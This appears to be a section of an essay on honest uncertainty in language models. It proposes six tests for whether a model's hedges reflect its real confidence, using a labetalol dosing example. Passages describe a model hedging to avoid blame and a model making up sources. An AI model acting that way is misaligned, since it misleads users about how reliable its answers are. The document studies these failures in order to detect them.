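In 2021, Anthropic researchers wrote that a model should "give accurate information" and also be "honest about itself and its internal state" (quoted in Keeling and Street). They added that imitating a humble expert would not be enough, so a model that has learned only the style of hedging does not meet their standard.

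### Six requirements and how to test them

The evidence on models and the rules for analysts suggest six requirements for honest hedging. Five have a counterpart in intelligence practice.

| Requirement | Counterpart in intelligence practice | Possible test on a model |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge depends causally on internal confidence | None that a reviewer can check | Teach the model invented facts, some consistent and some conflicting, and see whether its hedges follow |
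| One word keeps one meaning | Fixed likelihood terms | Compare the model's average confidence behind "probably" across subjects |
| Readers share that meaning | Published probability ranges | Ask people what probability the model's own sentences convey |
| Likelihood is separate from the quality of the basis | Separate sentences for likelihood and analytic confidence | Keep the odds the same and vary the amount of evidence |
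| The model names the source of its doubt | Stated causes of uncertainty | Remove the named cause and see whether the doubt goes away |
| Hedges don't serve to escape blame | A duty to make difficult judgments | Change who might complain about an error, but not the evidence |

The causal requirement is the hardest to verify from text alone. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Researchers could remove that cue by inventing 200 people and training a model on short biographies of them. Half the people, chosen at random, would have the same birthplace in every text, and the other half would have two conflicting birthplaces. The questions would look alike, so a model that relied on the shortcut would hedge equally often about both halves. If the model hedged more about the second half, and its sampled answers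 also varied more for them, its hedges would depend on what it had learned.

No agency could run this test on its analysts. It also can't ask an analyst the same question twenty times, because the analyst would remember the earlier answers. Models are easier to examine in this respect, which helps because a model's explanation of what it meant may be based only on imitation, whereas an agency can expect more than that from its analysts.

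To test whether a model separates how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is, researchers could show it two drug trials. In one, 6 of 20 patients had headaches, and in the other, 600 of 2,000 did. The model should use the same likelihood word for both but describe the larger trial as better evidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' results suggest that current models would be better at expressing the likelihood than the quality of the evidence.

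The comparison with analysts is weaker when a model answers from memory. An analyst can list the reports behind a judgment, but a model usually can't trace a fact to the texts it learned from. If it describes its sources anyway, it may be making them up. It can fairly say that it is answering from memory, and it can cite any pages it found by searching.

A single confidence score can't express the source of doubt. Yona and colleagues distinguish doubt about what the user meant, missing knowledge, and doubt about which rules the model should follow. "It depends on what you meant" suits the first case and "I don't recall" suits the second. Researchers can check a stated source of doubt by removing it. For example, if the stated source is that a benefit depends on where the user lives, adding "in Scotland" to the question should remove most of the doubt. If the model's answers still vary just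 as much, the explanation was wrong.

Judging whether a model hedges to avoid blame takes more care. Under ODNI's directive, intelligence reports "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A model has no career to protect, but its developer may fear lawsuits and its raters may reward caution, so training could produce the same evasive wording without any fear on the model's part. Researchers could test for this by asking the same medical question with and without a note that a regulator will review the answer. If the sampled answers stay the same but the hedges multiply, the extra hedges don't express uncertainty. It can be right for a model to advise seeing a doctor more often when the stakes rise, but the likelihood it states should not change.

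### One medical question, four answers

Suppose a patient asks a language model for the usual starting dose of labetalol, the blood pressure drug from Warren and colleagues' experiment. The correct answer is 100 mg twice a day. If the model gives that dose in 14 of 20 samples and 200 mg twice a day in the other six, its confidence in the correct dose is 0.7.

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
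|---|---|---|
| "It is 100 mg twice a day." | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "It is possibly 100 mg twice a day, but doses vary and you should always consult a professional." | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "It is probably 100 mg twice a day." | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| "It is probably 100 mg twice a day. I'm answering from memory and may be confusing this with 200 mg, so check with a pharmacist before taking it." | 0.7 | 1.0 |

(The decisiveness values are rough, based on how people read the hedges in surveys.)

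The flat answer is correct, but the patient gets no warning that six of the model's 20 samples doubled the dose. The answer with "possibly" gets the same score by understating the model's confidence. Its advice would fit any medical question, so the patient learns nothing from it about this one. "Doses vary" also gives the wrong reason for doubt, because the samples differed on the standard dose, not on how patients differ.

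"Probably" on its own gets a perfect score, but the patient could take it to mean that most people start on 100 mg. The longest answer prevents that misunderstanding by giving the likelihood and the basis for it in separate sentences. It also mentions the other dose, 200 mg, and researchers can confirm that this dose sometimes appears in the model's samples. If it had never appeared, the explanation would have been false, but the score would still have been 1.0 because the formula measures only how firmly the answer states the dose.

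Now suppose the model had learned the experiment's dangerous dose, 500 mg twice a day, and gave it in all 20 samples. Stating that dose without a hedge would be perfectly faithful, and the model could meet all six requirements. The patient would be safer with a model that looked up the dose before answering.
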